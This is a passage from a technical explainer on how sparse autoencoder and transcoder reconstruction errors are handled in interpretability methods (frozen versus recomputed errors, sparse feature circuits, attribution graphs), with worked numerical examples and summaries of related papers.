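| Natural indirect effect | $g(\hat{y} + \epsilon') - g(\hat{y} + \epsilon)$ | How does it change if the later error responds, but the later features stay as they were? |

Freezing the error therefore measures a natural direct effect. Leaving the error out of both runs measures a controlled direct effect with $e = 0$, and replacing it with its dataset average in both runs measures one with $e$ equal to that average.

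Whether an effect is "direct" or "indirect" depends on which variable counts as the mediator. The effect through features is direct with respect to the error, because it bypasses the error, but indirect with respect to the later features, because it passes through them. Marks and colleagues use "indirect effect" in another sense, for the change in output from patching a node, because that change is the part of the donor prompt's influence that flows through the node. The same change is a total effect when seen as the result of editing the node.

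Natural direct effects are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl points out, one would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, show that even a randomized crossover trial, in which patients receive each treatment in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. With a language model, however, a researcher can run the same prompt twice from the same starting point, save the error from the first run and insert it in the second. This measures the effect through features exactly, although it relies on an activation the model may never produce.

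### When the two parts add up

If the output is a linear function of the later activation, say $g(y) = r \cdot y$ for some fixed vector $r$, the total effect is the sum of the contributions from the features and the error:

$$r \cdot (y' - y) = r \cdot (\hat{y}' - \hat{y}) + r \cdot (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

For the second coordinate this is $0 = -0.96 + 0.96$. Only the computation after the later layer has to be linear. The SAE and the earlier blocks can be nonlinear, because the formula uses the actual reconstructions and errors they produced.

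With the threshold output, the separate effects do not add up to the total effect. If only the features respond, the second coordinate falls from 1 to 0.04 and the output stays at 0. If only the error responds, the coordinate rises to $1.6 + 0.36 = 1.96$ and the output rises to 0.96. If both respond, the coordinate stays at 1 and the output stays at 0. The separate effects therefore sum to 0.96, while the total effect is 0.

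The missing −0.96 is an interaction. Gao and colleagues define it as the difference that the mediator's response makes to the effect of the cause:

$$g(\hat{y}' + \epsilon') - g(\hat{y} + \epsilon') - g(\hat{y}' + \epsilon) + g(\hat{y} + \epsilon) = 0 - 0.96 - 0 + 0 = -0.96$$

The features' response does not change the output when the error is held at its old value, but it lowers the output by 0.96 when the error is at its new value. Either effect is a reasonable definition of what the features contribute. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls the first kind a pure natural direct effect and the second a total natural direct effect. Freezing the error always gives the pure effect. The paper notes that the choice between the two is often somewhat arbitrary, but it determines whether the interaction counts towards the direct or the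 indirect effect.

Interactions also make it risky to find the error's contribution by subtraction. Subtracting the effect through features from the total effect gives what Vansteelandt's *Mediation analysis*, following Robins and Greenland, calls the total indirect effect. It measures what the error's response adds once the features have responded. In the threshold example this is 0, although the error's response on its own raises the output by 0.96. Subtracting an effect measured with the error left out or averaged is worse, because that effect is a controlled direct effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when there is an interaction, the total effect minus a controlled direct effect has no meaningful causal interpretation.

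The total effect can be large even when both separate effects are zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything alone. Similarly, suppose an output stays at zero until some coordinate has risen by 1, and the features and the error each raise it by 0.6. Neither changes the output alone, but together they raise the coordinate by 1.2, which is enough to change it.

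Statements such as "70 percent of the effect goes through features" can therefore be misleading. In the numerical example, the effect through features is 136 percent of the total effect on the first coordinate, and the percentage is undefined on the second coordinate because the total effect there is zero. Reporting both effects in the units of the output is safer.

### Freezing errors at several layers

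When several later layers have SAEs, freezing the error at the first changes what the next one encodes, and so on through the model. To see how this can build up, suppose three later layers all use the same dictionary and the blocks between them pass their input on unchanged.

| Later layer | Activation, errors recomputed | Activation, errors frozen | Feature 2's coefficient, errors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
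| First | (0, 1) | (−0.72, 0.04) | 0.8 |
| Second | (0, 1) | (−1.2, −0.6) | 0 |
| Third | (0, 1) | (−1.2, −0.6) | 0 |

At the second layer, the SAE encodes $(-0.72, 0.04)$. Both features have negative scores, so the reconstruction is zero and only the frozen error remains. The researcher edited only feature 1, but feature 2 is also inactive by the second layer. The effect on the second coordinate has grown from −0.96 to −1.6, while the total effect is still 0. SAEs that reconstruct better should drift less, though through the same mechanism.

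A linear approximation shows which influences freezing removes. Let $\delta$ be the edit, and let the matrix $J_k$ describe how the block before later layer $k$ responds to a small change. If the set of active features stays the same, the reconstruction responds to a change in the activation through another matrix, $P_k = \sum_i v_i w_i^\top$, where the sum runs over the active features. The change in the activation at later layer $n$ is then

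$$\text{recomputed: } J_n \cdots J_2 J_1\, \delta, \qquad \text{frozen: } P_n J_n \cdots P_2 J_2\, P_1 J_1\, \delta$$

At each layer a change can pass through the reconstruction, given by $P_k$, or through the error, given by $I - P_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Over $n$ layers there are $2^n$ routes. The total effect is the sum over all of them, and freezing every error keeps only the route that passes through the reconstruction at every layer. With ten later layers, that is one route out of 1,024, though it may still account for most of the effect if the SAEs are good.

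Some of the lost routes involve features. If an edit changes the error at one layer and that error changes a feature at the next, freezing the error also removes that change in the feature. "Effect through features" therefore means the effect that travels through features at every layer with a dictionary. Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect covers this case. It deactivates the unwanted paths by giving each later computation the old value of any input that arrives along them, and lets everything else respond to the edit.

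The contributions of the separate errors need not add up either. In the example, freezing the error at only the first or only the second later layer changes the effect on the second coordinate from 0 to −0.96. Freezing both changes it to −1.6 instead of −1.92, because feature 2 has already reached zero and can't fall further. Daniel and colleagues count the ways to decompose a total effect with two mediators when the first can affect the second, as an earlier error can affect a later one. There are four routes, through neither mediator, either one alone or both, and each route has eight possible effects, depending on the values the researcher uses for the others. Choosing one effect per route gives 4,096 combinations, of which 24 always add up to the total effect. Measuring every route with the others at their original values is not one of the 24. Daniel and colleagues consider it impractical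 to compare all the decompositions even for three mediators, and a deep model can have an error at every token position in dozens of layers.

Some of these route effects require a mediator to have two values at once. For instance, the second error might have to depend on the old value of the first error while the output depends on its new value. Gao and colleagues exclude such quantities because they cannot be identified from data on people. In a language model, one could compute them by running the relevant part twice, but each would be useful only for a very narrow question.

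The effect through features also depends on how many SAEs the researcher attaches. If the researcher adds an SAE at one more layer and freezes the error there too, the measured effect can change even though the model, prompt and edit are the same. The total effect does not change. A paper that reports an effect through features should therefore list the SAEs its authors used and the layers and token positions where they froze the error.

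## Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

In a sparse feature circuit, both features and errors are nodes, and edges show how strongly one node influences another. To build one, Marks and colleagues attach an SAE to the output of every attention sublayer, to the output of every MLP and to the residual stream after every layer. Pythia-70M has 19 SAEs, including one for the embeddings, and Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers, has 78. Each SAE leaves an error at every token position, so the choice between freezing and recomputing arises throughout the graph. The method freezes errors at some steps and recomputes them at others, as detailed in an appendix on gradients.

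### Scoring the nodes

The first step is to replace each activation with the sum of its reconstruction and its error, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The coefficients and the error are now separate variables, so a researcher can set them or compute gradients with respect to them. Each coefficient and each error at each token position becomes a node. A feature node is a single number, while an error node is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation (512 in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B).

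The main test case is subject-verb agreement, as in the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". In some of the prompts, a second noun comes between subject and verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). The metric $m$ again compares the two verb forms. A node's score is its indirect effect, the change in $m$ when that node alone takes its donor value $a_d$:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(\text{recipient} \mid a = a_d) - m(\text{recipient})$$

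An exact measurement needs a separate run for every node, and Pythia-70M's SAEs have over 600,000 features between them. Marks and colleagues therefore use gradients. The cheaper of their two estimates, attribution patching, multiplies the node's change by the slope of the metric at the recipient's value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_r} \cdot (a_d - a_r)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once.

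In the two-dimensional example, let the recipient be $(2, 1)$, the donor $(0, 2)$ and the metric the second coordinate. Feature 1 scores 0 because its direction has no second coordinate. Feature 2 falls from 2 to 1.6 and scores $0.8 \cdot (-0.4) = -0.32$. The error's second coordinate rises from −0.6 to 0.72, so the error scores 1.32. The three scores add up to 1, the change from swapping the whole activation, although the features' combined score is negative. With attribution patching, the scores at one SAE always add up to the estimate for the whole activation, so the error node's score measures how much of the prompt difference the features do not capture.

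Attribution patching fails when the slope at the recipient's value doesn't represent the slope between that value and the donor's. Suppose the metric is $\max(0,\ y_2 - 1)$, where $y_2$ is the second coordinate. The recipient has $y_2 = 1$, exactly at the threshold, where software usually takes the slope to be zero. The error node therefore scores 0, even though patching it would raise the metric by 1.32. The second estimate, integrated gradients, averages the slope over ten evenly spaced values between the donor's and the recipient's. All ten are above the threshold, so the estimate is correct.

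Integrated gradients requires more computation than attribution patching because nodes that depend on one another need separate passes. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for their main experiments. They then averaged each node's score over the dataset and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value.

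### Edges into and out of errors

The weight of an edge from a node $u$ to a later node $d$ comes from a two-stage intervention. First, $u$ takes its donor value while every node between $u$ and $d$ keeps its recipient value. This gives a new value for $d$. The researcher then inserts that value of $d$ into an otherwise unedited run and records the change in the metric. The linear estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, d \cdot (u_d - u_r)$$

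where $M$ is the set of nodes in between, and the subscript means that the gradient treats them as constants. Everything after $d$ may respond.

Under this definition, error nodes have both incoming and outgoing edges, while those in the attribution graphs of the next section have only outgoing ones. In the numerical example, the metric is the second coordinate. When the researcher zeroes feature 1 at the first layer, that feature has the following edges to the later layer:

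| Edge from feature 1 to | Change in the later node | Slope of the metric | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later feature 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Later feature 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.96 |
| Later error | (0.72, 0.96) | (0, 1) | 0.96 |

The weights sum to 0, which is also feature 1's node score and the total effect of the edit. A graph with no edges into errors would include the −0.96 edge and nothing to offset it. But filtering nodes by score drops feature 1 from the circuit, because a score of 0 fails any threshold, even though two strong edges leave the feature.

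Computing the edges into an error node naively would take one backward pass for each coordinate of the error, because the error is a vector. Marks and colleagues need only two passes, whatever the width of the model. The first finds the metric's gradient with respect to the error. They then treat that gradient as a constant, take its dot product with the error, and differentiate the resulting number in the second pass.

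The formula probably overstates some edges into error nodes because it uses slopes from the recipient prompt, where many of the donor's features are inactive. For example, changing "The teacher" to "The teachers" should activate features for plural subjects. But an inactive feature has a slope of zero, so it receives no incoming edge, and the linear estimate assigns its share of the change to the error node. If the researcher instead ran the later SAE on the changed activation, the plural feature could become active and account for that share.

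### What the gradients do at the error

The equations above assume that the software returns the right gradients, which takes some care. Call the activation that arrives at an SAE $x^u$ (for upstream) and the one that leaves it $x^d$ (for downstream). The natural code computes the reconstruction, subtracts it to get the error, and adds the two together. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, the gradient for a feature's coefficient is then

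$$\nabla_{c_i} m = \nabla_{x^d} m \cdot \nabla_{c_i}\big(\hat{x} + x^u - \hat{x}\big) = 0$$

If the coefficient rises slightly, the reconstruction gains a little of $v_i$ and the error loses the same amount, so every feature in the model would score zero. The same cancellation happens when the error is computed after an edit.

The remedy is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass:

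$$x^d = \hat{x} + \text{stopgrad}(x^u - \hat{x})$$

This freezes the error at the layer of the feature being scored, so the error no longer changes with the coefficient and the feature's gradient becomes the correct value, $\nabla_{x^d} m \cdot v_i$.

The stop-gradient also creates a problem for nodes in earlier layers. These nodes affect $x^d$ through both the reconstruction and the error, but the stop-gradient blocks the path through the error. This leaves the gradient multiplied by the reconstruction's matrix $P$, which is the frozen-error response from the previous section.

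Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they overwrite the gradient at the incoming activation with the gradient at the outgoing one:

$$\nabla_{x^u} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x^d} m$$

For earlier nodes, the pass-through gradient equals the original model's gradient, because the SAE's reconstruction and recomputed error together pass on any small change in full. The reconstruction turns a small change $\delta$ into $P\delta$, and the recomputed error turns it into $(I - P)\delta$, which add up to $\delta$. The gradient therefore estimates the effect of changing an earlier node when the error is recomputed.

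The two-dimensional example shows how large the difference is. Every row of the table uses a stop-gradient at the first layer, which gives feature 1 at that layer a usable gradient. The rows differ only in the code at the later layer. The last two columns give the estimated effect on each coordinate of zeroing feature 1.

| Code at the later layer | Do the later features get gradients? | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
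|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | No | −2 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | −2.72 | −0.96 |
| Stop-gradient and pass-through | Yes | −2 | 0 |

The second row matches the effect through features from the previous section, and the third matches the total effect. Plain subtraction also gives the right answer for the earlier feature, but it zeroes the scores of all the later ones.

A node score in a sparse feature circuit is thus an estimate of a total effect. It holds the error fixed where the feature is and lets every later error respond. Marks and colleagues mention an equivalent method that makes this plain, though they don't use it. One can run the model with no SAEs spliced in, find $\nabla_x m$ at each activation, and compute

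$$\nabla_{c_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i, \qquad \nabla_\epsilon m = \nabla_x m$$

The node scores measure total effects, so they don't depend on later dictionaries. The edge weights do, because computing them holds the nodes in between constant, including the error nodes.

Someone who copies only half of this recipe can get a graph that looks reasonable and has the wrong scores. Other splices need similar care. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses

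$$\tilde{x} = x + \hat{x} - \text{stopgrad}(\hat{x})$$

which leaves the forward pass unchanged and gives each feature the correct gradient. It works well for one SAE at a time. If a researcher used it at several layers at once, though, earlier nodes would receive $I + P$ times the gradient, which counts the reconstructed part twice. The estimated effect on the first coordinate in the example would be −4.72 instead of −2.

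### Testing a circuit with and without its errors

To check whether a circuit accounts for the behavior, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside the circuit set to its average over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the same average for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every node is set to its average value. A circuit that matches the full model on this metric scores 1. The researchers leave the first third of the circuit out of the test because early nodes mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences use different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

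In sparse feature circuits, about 100 nodes explain most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 do so in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits need roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of the performance. The comparison somewhat favors feature circuits, because an error node counts as one node but contains as many numbers as a full activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test with the errors removed.

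Removing the attention and MLP errors reduces performance moderately, and removing the residual-stream errors as well reduces it severely. Adding more features then can't bring performance back to the full model's level. This fits the losses reported earlier for the same Pythia SAEs. The small circuits are real, but they depend on residual-stream errors that nobody has interpreted.

The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps everything else. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminates the model's performance on the task, even with every error left in place. So the model can't do the task with the errors alone, though it needs them to do it well.

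Marks and colleagues don't state whether an error in the circuit keeps its original value during these tests or changes with the activation. Their definition implies that it changes. They intervene only on nodes outside the circuit, so the model computes the circuit's nodes from the inputs they receive, and an error in the circuit is the difference between the altered activation and its reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses the same metric for neurons, is more explicit and describes the ablation as "retaining the remaining computation" for the other nodes.

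Recomputing is also the better choice for this kind of test, because recomputed errors depend only on what the ablated model still computes. Errors frozen at their values from the intact run would contain the results of computations that the test is meant to remove. If an early feature identified the subject as plural and some of that information ended up in a later error, ablating the feature would not remove the information from that error. Some of the performance attributed to a circuit could then come from nodes outside it.

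*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) follows Marks and colleagues' protocol but excludes the reconstruction errors and the attention and MLP SAEs to allow a fair comparison with its own method, which has no error nodes. Faithfulness scores from papers that treat errors differently shouldn't be compared directly.

### Holding every error fixed

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made the opposite choice. They ask whether a task's circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples, and specific, meaning that removing them hurts that task more than others. Most of the paper is about neurons and whole components (attention heads and MLPs) in five models. An appendix repeats the experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using one residual-stream SAE per layer, each with about 16,000 features.

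They compute each error on the clean input and hold it fixed while they zero-ablate features. Since the SAEs are part of the forward pass at all 26 layers, an ablation can change later features but not later errors. They therefore measure the effect that passes through features, whereas Marks and colleagues' node scores estimate total effects. The fixed errors are also large. On the task prompts, the features leave 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22.

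The six tasks include two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. For each example, the researchers form a circuit from the top 10 percent of the scored features. A task's circuit consists of the features that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. The table gives averages over the six tasks, except for the component reuse figure, which is a range.

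| | Features | Neurons | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 17.3% | 9.4% | 91–100% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 28.3% | 29.7% | −0.2% |

The losses in the second row are percentages of the model's normal accuracy on the task. Feature circuits, much like neuron circuits, are specific to their tasks but vary a great deal between examples, while component circuits recur almost completely and aren't specific at all. The main advantage of feature circuits is that they are smaller, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Most of their lead over neuron circuits in consistency comes from addition, where the reuse figure is 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar consistency on the three tasks tested.

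Li and Subramani also compared each ablation with ablating a random set of the same size. On addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, ablating the feature circuit removed 57 to 75 percent more of the model's normal accuracy than ablating the random set did. On the logic task and the Mary-and-John task, the difference was near zero.

Frozen errors complicate the comparison between features and neurons. When the researchers ablate neurons, everything later in the model can change in response, but when they ablate features, every later error keeps its value from the intact prompt. This could make feature circuits look less important, because the errors preserve information about the answer. It could also make them look more important, because a frozen error can't change to compensate for the lost feature, and the discrepancies build up over the layers. Repeating the ablations with recomputed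 errors would show whether freezing understates or overstates the circuits' importance.

One result limits the first possibility. In the Mary-and-John task, ablating all 256 features of the task's circuit left accuracy at 100 percent, which may have been because the frozen errors still contained the names. But when the researchers ablated each example's own top features instead, with the errors frozen in the same way, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. The frozen errors did not make up for the missing features. This supports Li and Subramani's explanation that the features common to all examples encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

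### Do errors act through later features?

Residual-stream errors might influence the output by passing information along to later errors, out of reach of any dictionary, or by feeding into later features. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues investigated this in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a project at AI Safety Camp, a collaborative research program. They studied Gemma-2-2B on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls".

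They first reproduced the finding that removing residual-stream errors does far more damage than removing the others. They also found that average faithfulness can mislead. When the model is unsure of the verb, the denominator in the formula is close to zero and the score for that prompt can be enormous. After they kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of the total, the score of a circuit with roughly 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. (They averaged the scores of individual prompts. Marks and colleagues' formula averages the metric before dividing, which should make it less sensitive to such cases, but it would still hide a split like this one.)

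In the published circuit for these sentences, the most important errors are at the last token, and strong edges connect them across many layers. A feature for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that the errors at earlier layers contain partial results, which the model assembles over several layers and which no single layer's SAE represents as a feature. But the residual stream also carries earlier errors forward unchanged, so the edges could arise simply because SAEs at neighboring layers miss the same directions.

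In their main experiment, they set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their averages in every layer except the last two, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. They then kept the errors at their averages and restored selected later features to their values from the intact run. If the errors work by helping the model compute those features, restoring the features should raise faithfulness again.

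Restoring the top 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness most of the way back, to between 0.75 and 0.85 depending on the variant. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone was not enough, so the original guess was too narrow. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

In the terms of the previous section, the errors are the cause and the later features are the mediator. Ablating the errors causes a total loss of 0.87. When the features are held at their original values, the loss is 0.15 to 0.25. This is the natural direct effect, the part that bypasses those features. On this reading, roughly three quarters or more of the loss occurs because removing the errors changes a few dozen features.

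That is good but not conclusive evidence that the errors act largely through later features on this task. The restored features probably encode whether the subject is plural, so restoring them supplies most of the answer, however the model normally computes it. Kutsyk and colleagues point out that there could also be a second route that runs only through errors. If the two routes carry the same information, restoring one would hide the loss of the other.

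A commenter on the post raised a different objection, based on *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which divides SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. The paper's analysis suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn. If the restoration experiment depends on that part, the errors may contain no partial results, and removing them may just give the later layers inputs unlike those in training. One of the post's authors replied that patching in an error from the other prompt pushes the model towards the other verb form, which is hard to explain unless the error contains information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this weakens the objection, but thought both explanations might be partly true.

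The error node at layer 24 doesn't fit the pattern. Patching it hurts the prediction, yet two of the strongest edges in the circuit lead into it, and both are positive. This is consistent with the formulas, though Kutsyk and colleagues found it strange. The node score multiplies the metric's slope by the error's entire change between the two prompts, while each incoming edge score multiplies the same slope by the change that one earlier node causes. The node score can therefore be negative despite two strong positive edges, if the other inputs outweigh them.

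The restoration result also affects how to interpret an experiment with frozen errors. Suppose an edit at layer 5 changes the errors in layers 11 to 18, where ablating them did the most damage, and those errors help the model compute the plural-subject features. Freezing the errors then hides part of the features' response, so they can look less sensitive to the edit than they are. Kutsyk and colleagues removed errors entirely rather than editing a feature and tracking how the errors changed, so their experiment doesn't show how large this loss is for a typical edit.

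## Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens, and each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. Anthropic introduced the current form of these graphs in March 2025. Error nodes in an attribution graph have only outgoing edges, whereas those in a sparse feature circuit also have incoming ones. Each error is frozen at its value on the original prompt. This makes the edges exact, but the graph can't show where an error comes from or how it would respond to an edit.

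### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature has a separate direction $v_i^{(\ell)}$ for every layer $\ell$ it writes to. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i \,:\, \ell_i \le \ell} c_i\, v_i^{(\ell)}$$

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

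Errors of this size compound when the transcoder replaces the MLPs without correction, so the researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's prediction and add the error measured on that prompt as a constant at each layer and token position. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each token takes from the tokens before it, and normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before it enters a sublayer.

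All activations and outputs of the local replacement model match the real model's on the original prompt, but they generally don't on other prompts, because the error terms are specific to the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

If a researcher edits a feature in the local replacement model, later features can change, but later errors, attention patterns and normalization stay frozen. The resulting change in the output is therefore the effect through features.

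### Why the edges add up exactly

An attention head is linear in its input vectors when its attention weights are fixed, and normalization is linear when its denominator is fixed. Each MLP output is now a sum of feature directions, scaled by their coefficients, plus a constant error. The residual stream at any point is therefore a linear function of the token embeddings, the earlier features' coefficients and the earlier errors. A feature's encoder takes a dot product with that stream, so the feature's score splits into one contribution per earlier node.

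For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ with encoder vector $w_t$, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = c_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(v_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, w_t$$

where $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up every route from layer $\ell$ to the target through residual connections and frozen attention heads. An error has a single vector and no coefficient, so its edge is simpler:

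$$A_{\epsilon \to t} = \epsilon^{\top} J_{\epsilon \to t}\, w_t$$

The target's score is the sum of its incoming edges, plus any bias. The selection rule then converts the score into a coefficient, which is the only nonlinear step left.

This sum requires error terms that stay constant. Without the error terms, the edges would account for the input a feature receives in a model made only of transcoders. If the errors varied with the residual stream, each one would include the original MLP's response, and the calculation would no longer be linear.

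For example, suppose a two-layer model without attention processes one token, and each layer has its own transcoder. The token's embedding is $(2, 1)$, and the two encoder vectors are the feature directions from the earlier SAE example.

- Feature 1, at layer 1, has encoder vector $(1, 0)$, so its coefficient is 2. Its direction is $(0, 0.5)$, so the transcoder predicts an MLP output of $(0, 1)$. The true output is $(0.5, 1.5)$ and the error is $(0.5, 0.5)$.
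- Feature 2, at layer 2, has encoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. It reads the stream $(2, 1) + (0.5, 1.5) = (2.5, 2.5)$, which gives a coefficient of 3.5. Its direction is $(0, 1)$, so the predicted output is $(0, 3.5)$. The true output is $(0, 4)$ and the error is $(0, 0.5)$.

The model's output is the second coordinate of the final stream, $2.5 + 4 = 6.5$.

| Edge from | To feature 2 | To the output |
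|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Error at layer 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | – | 3.5 |
| Error at layer 2 | – | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 6.5 |

### What happens when errors have no inputs

The graph treats an error node as a constant, so changing an earlier node can't change it, and no edge leads into it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the example, the layer-1 MLP computes its output from the embedding, so its error depends on the token just as feature 1 does. But the graph has an edge from the token to feature 1 and none from the token to the error. A researcher who traces feature 2 back to its causes finds that a fifth of its input comes from the layer-1 error, and can't trace that fifth any further.

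The missing edges also affect predictions about edits. Suppose the researcher sets feature 1 to zero. According to the graph, the output falls by 1 directly and by another 0.8 because feature 2 drops to 2.7, a total change of −1.8. In the real model, the layer-2 MLP receives $(2.5, 1.5)$ and computes a new output. If that output is $(0, 3.6)$, the error has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 and the true change is −1.4. If it is $(0, 3.0)$, the error has fallen to 0.3 and the true change is −2.0. The graph predicts −1.8 in both cases because no edge carries the edit's effect through the error.

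In some graphs, error nodes obscure most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, with erratic capitalization and many scrambled words, that the model refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated those features. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt is very unlike typical text and the transcoder probably reconstructs it badly. This is still a serious limitation, because unusual prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

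### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. To compute them, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both scores. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the tokens and passes only through features.

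In the example, errors supply none of feature 1's input, 20 percent of feature 2's and 15 percent of the output node's. If the output node has a weight of 1, completeness is 0.86. Replacement is lower, at 0.74, because an error anywhere along a path excludes that part of the path from the score, even if the graph explains the other steps well.

Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both dictionaries have 10 million features.

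| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain nearly the same share of each step but very different shares of whole paths, probably mostly because their paths differ in length. On another prompt, paths from token to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step avoids errors with probability equal to the completeness score, a whole path avoids them with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer ones, close to the measured replacement scores.

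Shorter paths aren't always more faithful, however. On an analogy prompt whose answer is Denmark, the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the real model does amplify the concept layer by layer, the cross-layer graph omits that process and still gets a better replacement score. A LessWrong post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, argues that common sparsity penalties encourage such shortcuts. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk.

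Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are well above the scores in the table, although the transcoders explain only 70 to 80 percent of the variance. Differences in models and prompts may fully account for the gap. Scores also vary with conversation length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose from two turns to six, for reasons not yet known.

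Pruning also changes the scores. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors when they recompute the scores. On one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, also scores subgraphs that users select by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that only the features a user has grouped count towards completeness there. A low score can therefore result from removing many nodes as well as from the transcoder's own errors.

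Neither score measures how the errors would respond to an edit. In the example, the layer-2 error supplies only 8 percent of the output, but when it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 it cancels half of the effect through feature 2. An error can also be large but hardly change after an edit. Testing how errors respond requires an intervention in the original model.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Editing a cross-layer feature can count the same effect twice if the change in the feature's contribution is added at every layer it writes to while the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this method for that reason. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the real layer-3 MLP responds to layer 2's output. Changing layer 2's output already changes layer 3's through the model's own computation, and adding the feature's contribution at layer 3 changes it again.

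They use constrained patching instead. The researcher chooses a range of layers and computes the edited MLP outputs for that range in advance from the original run:

$$y^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}} = y^{(\ell)} + (c_i' - c_i)\, v_i^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{for each layer } \ell \text{ in the range}$$

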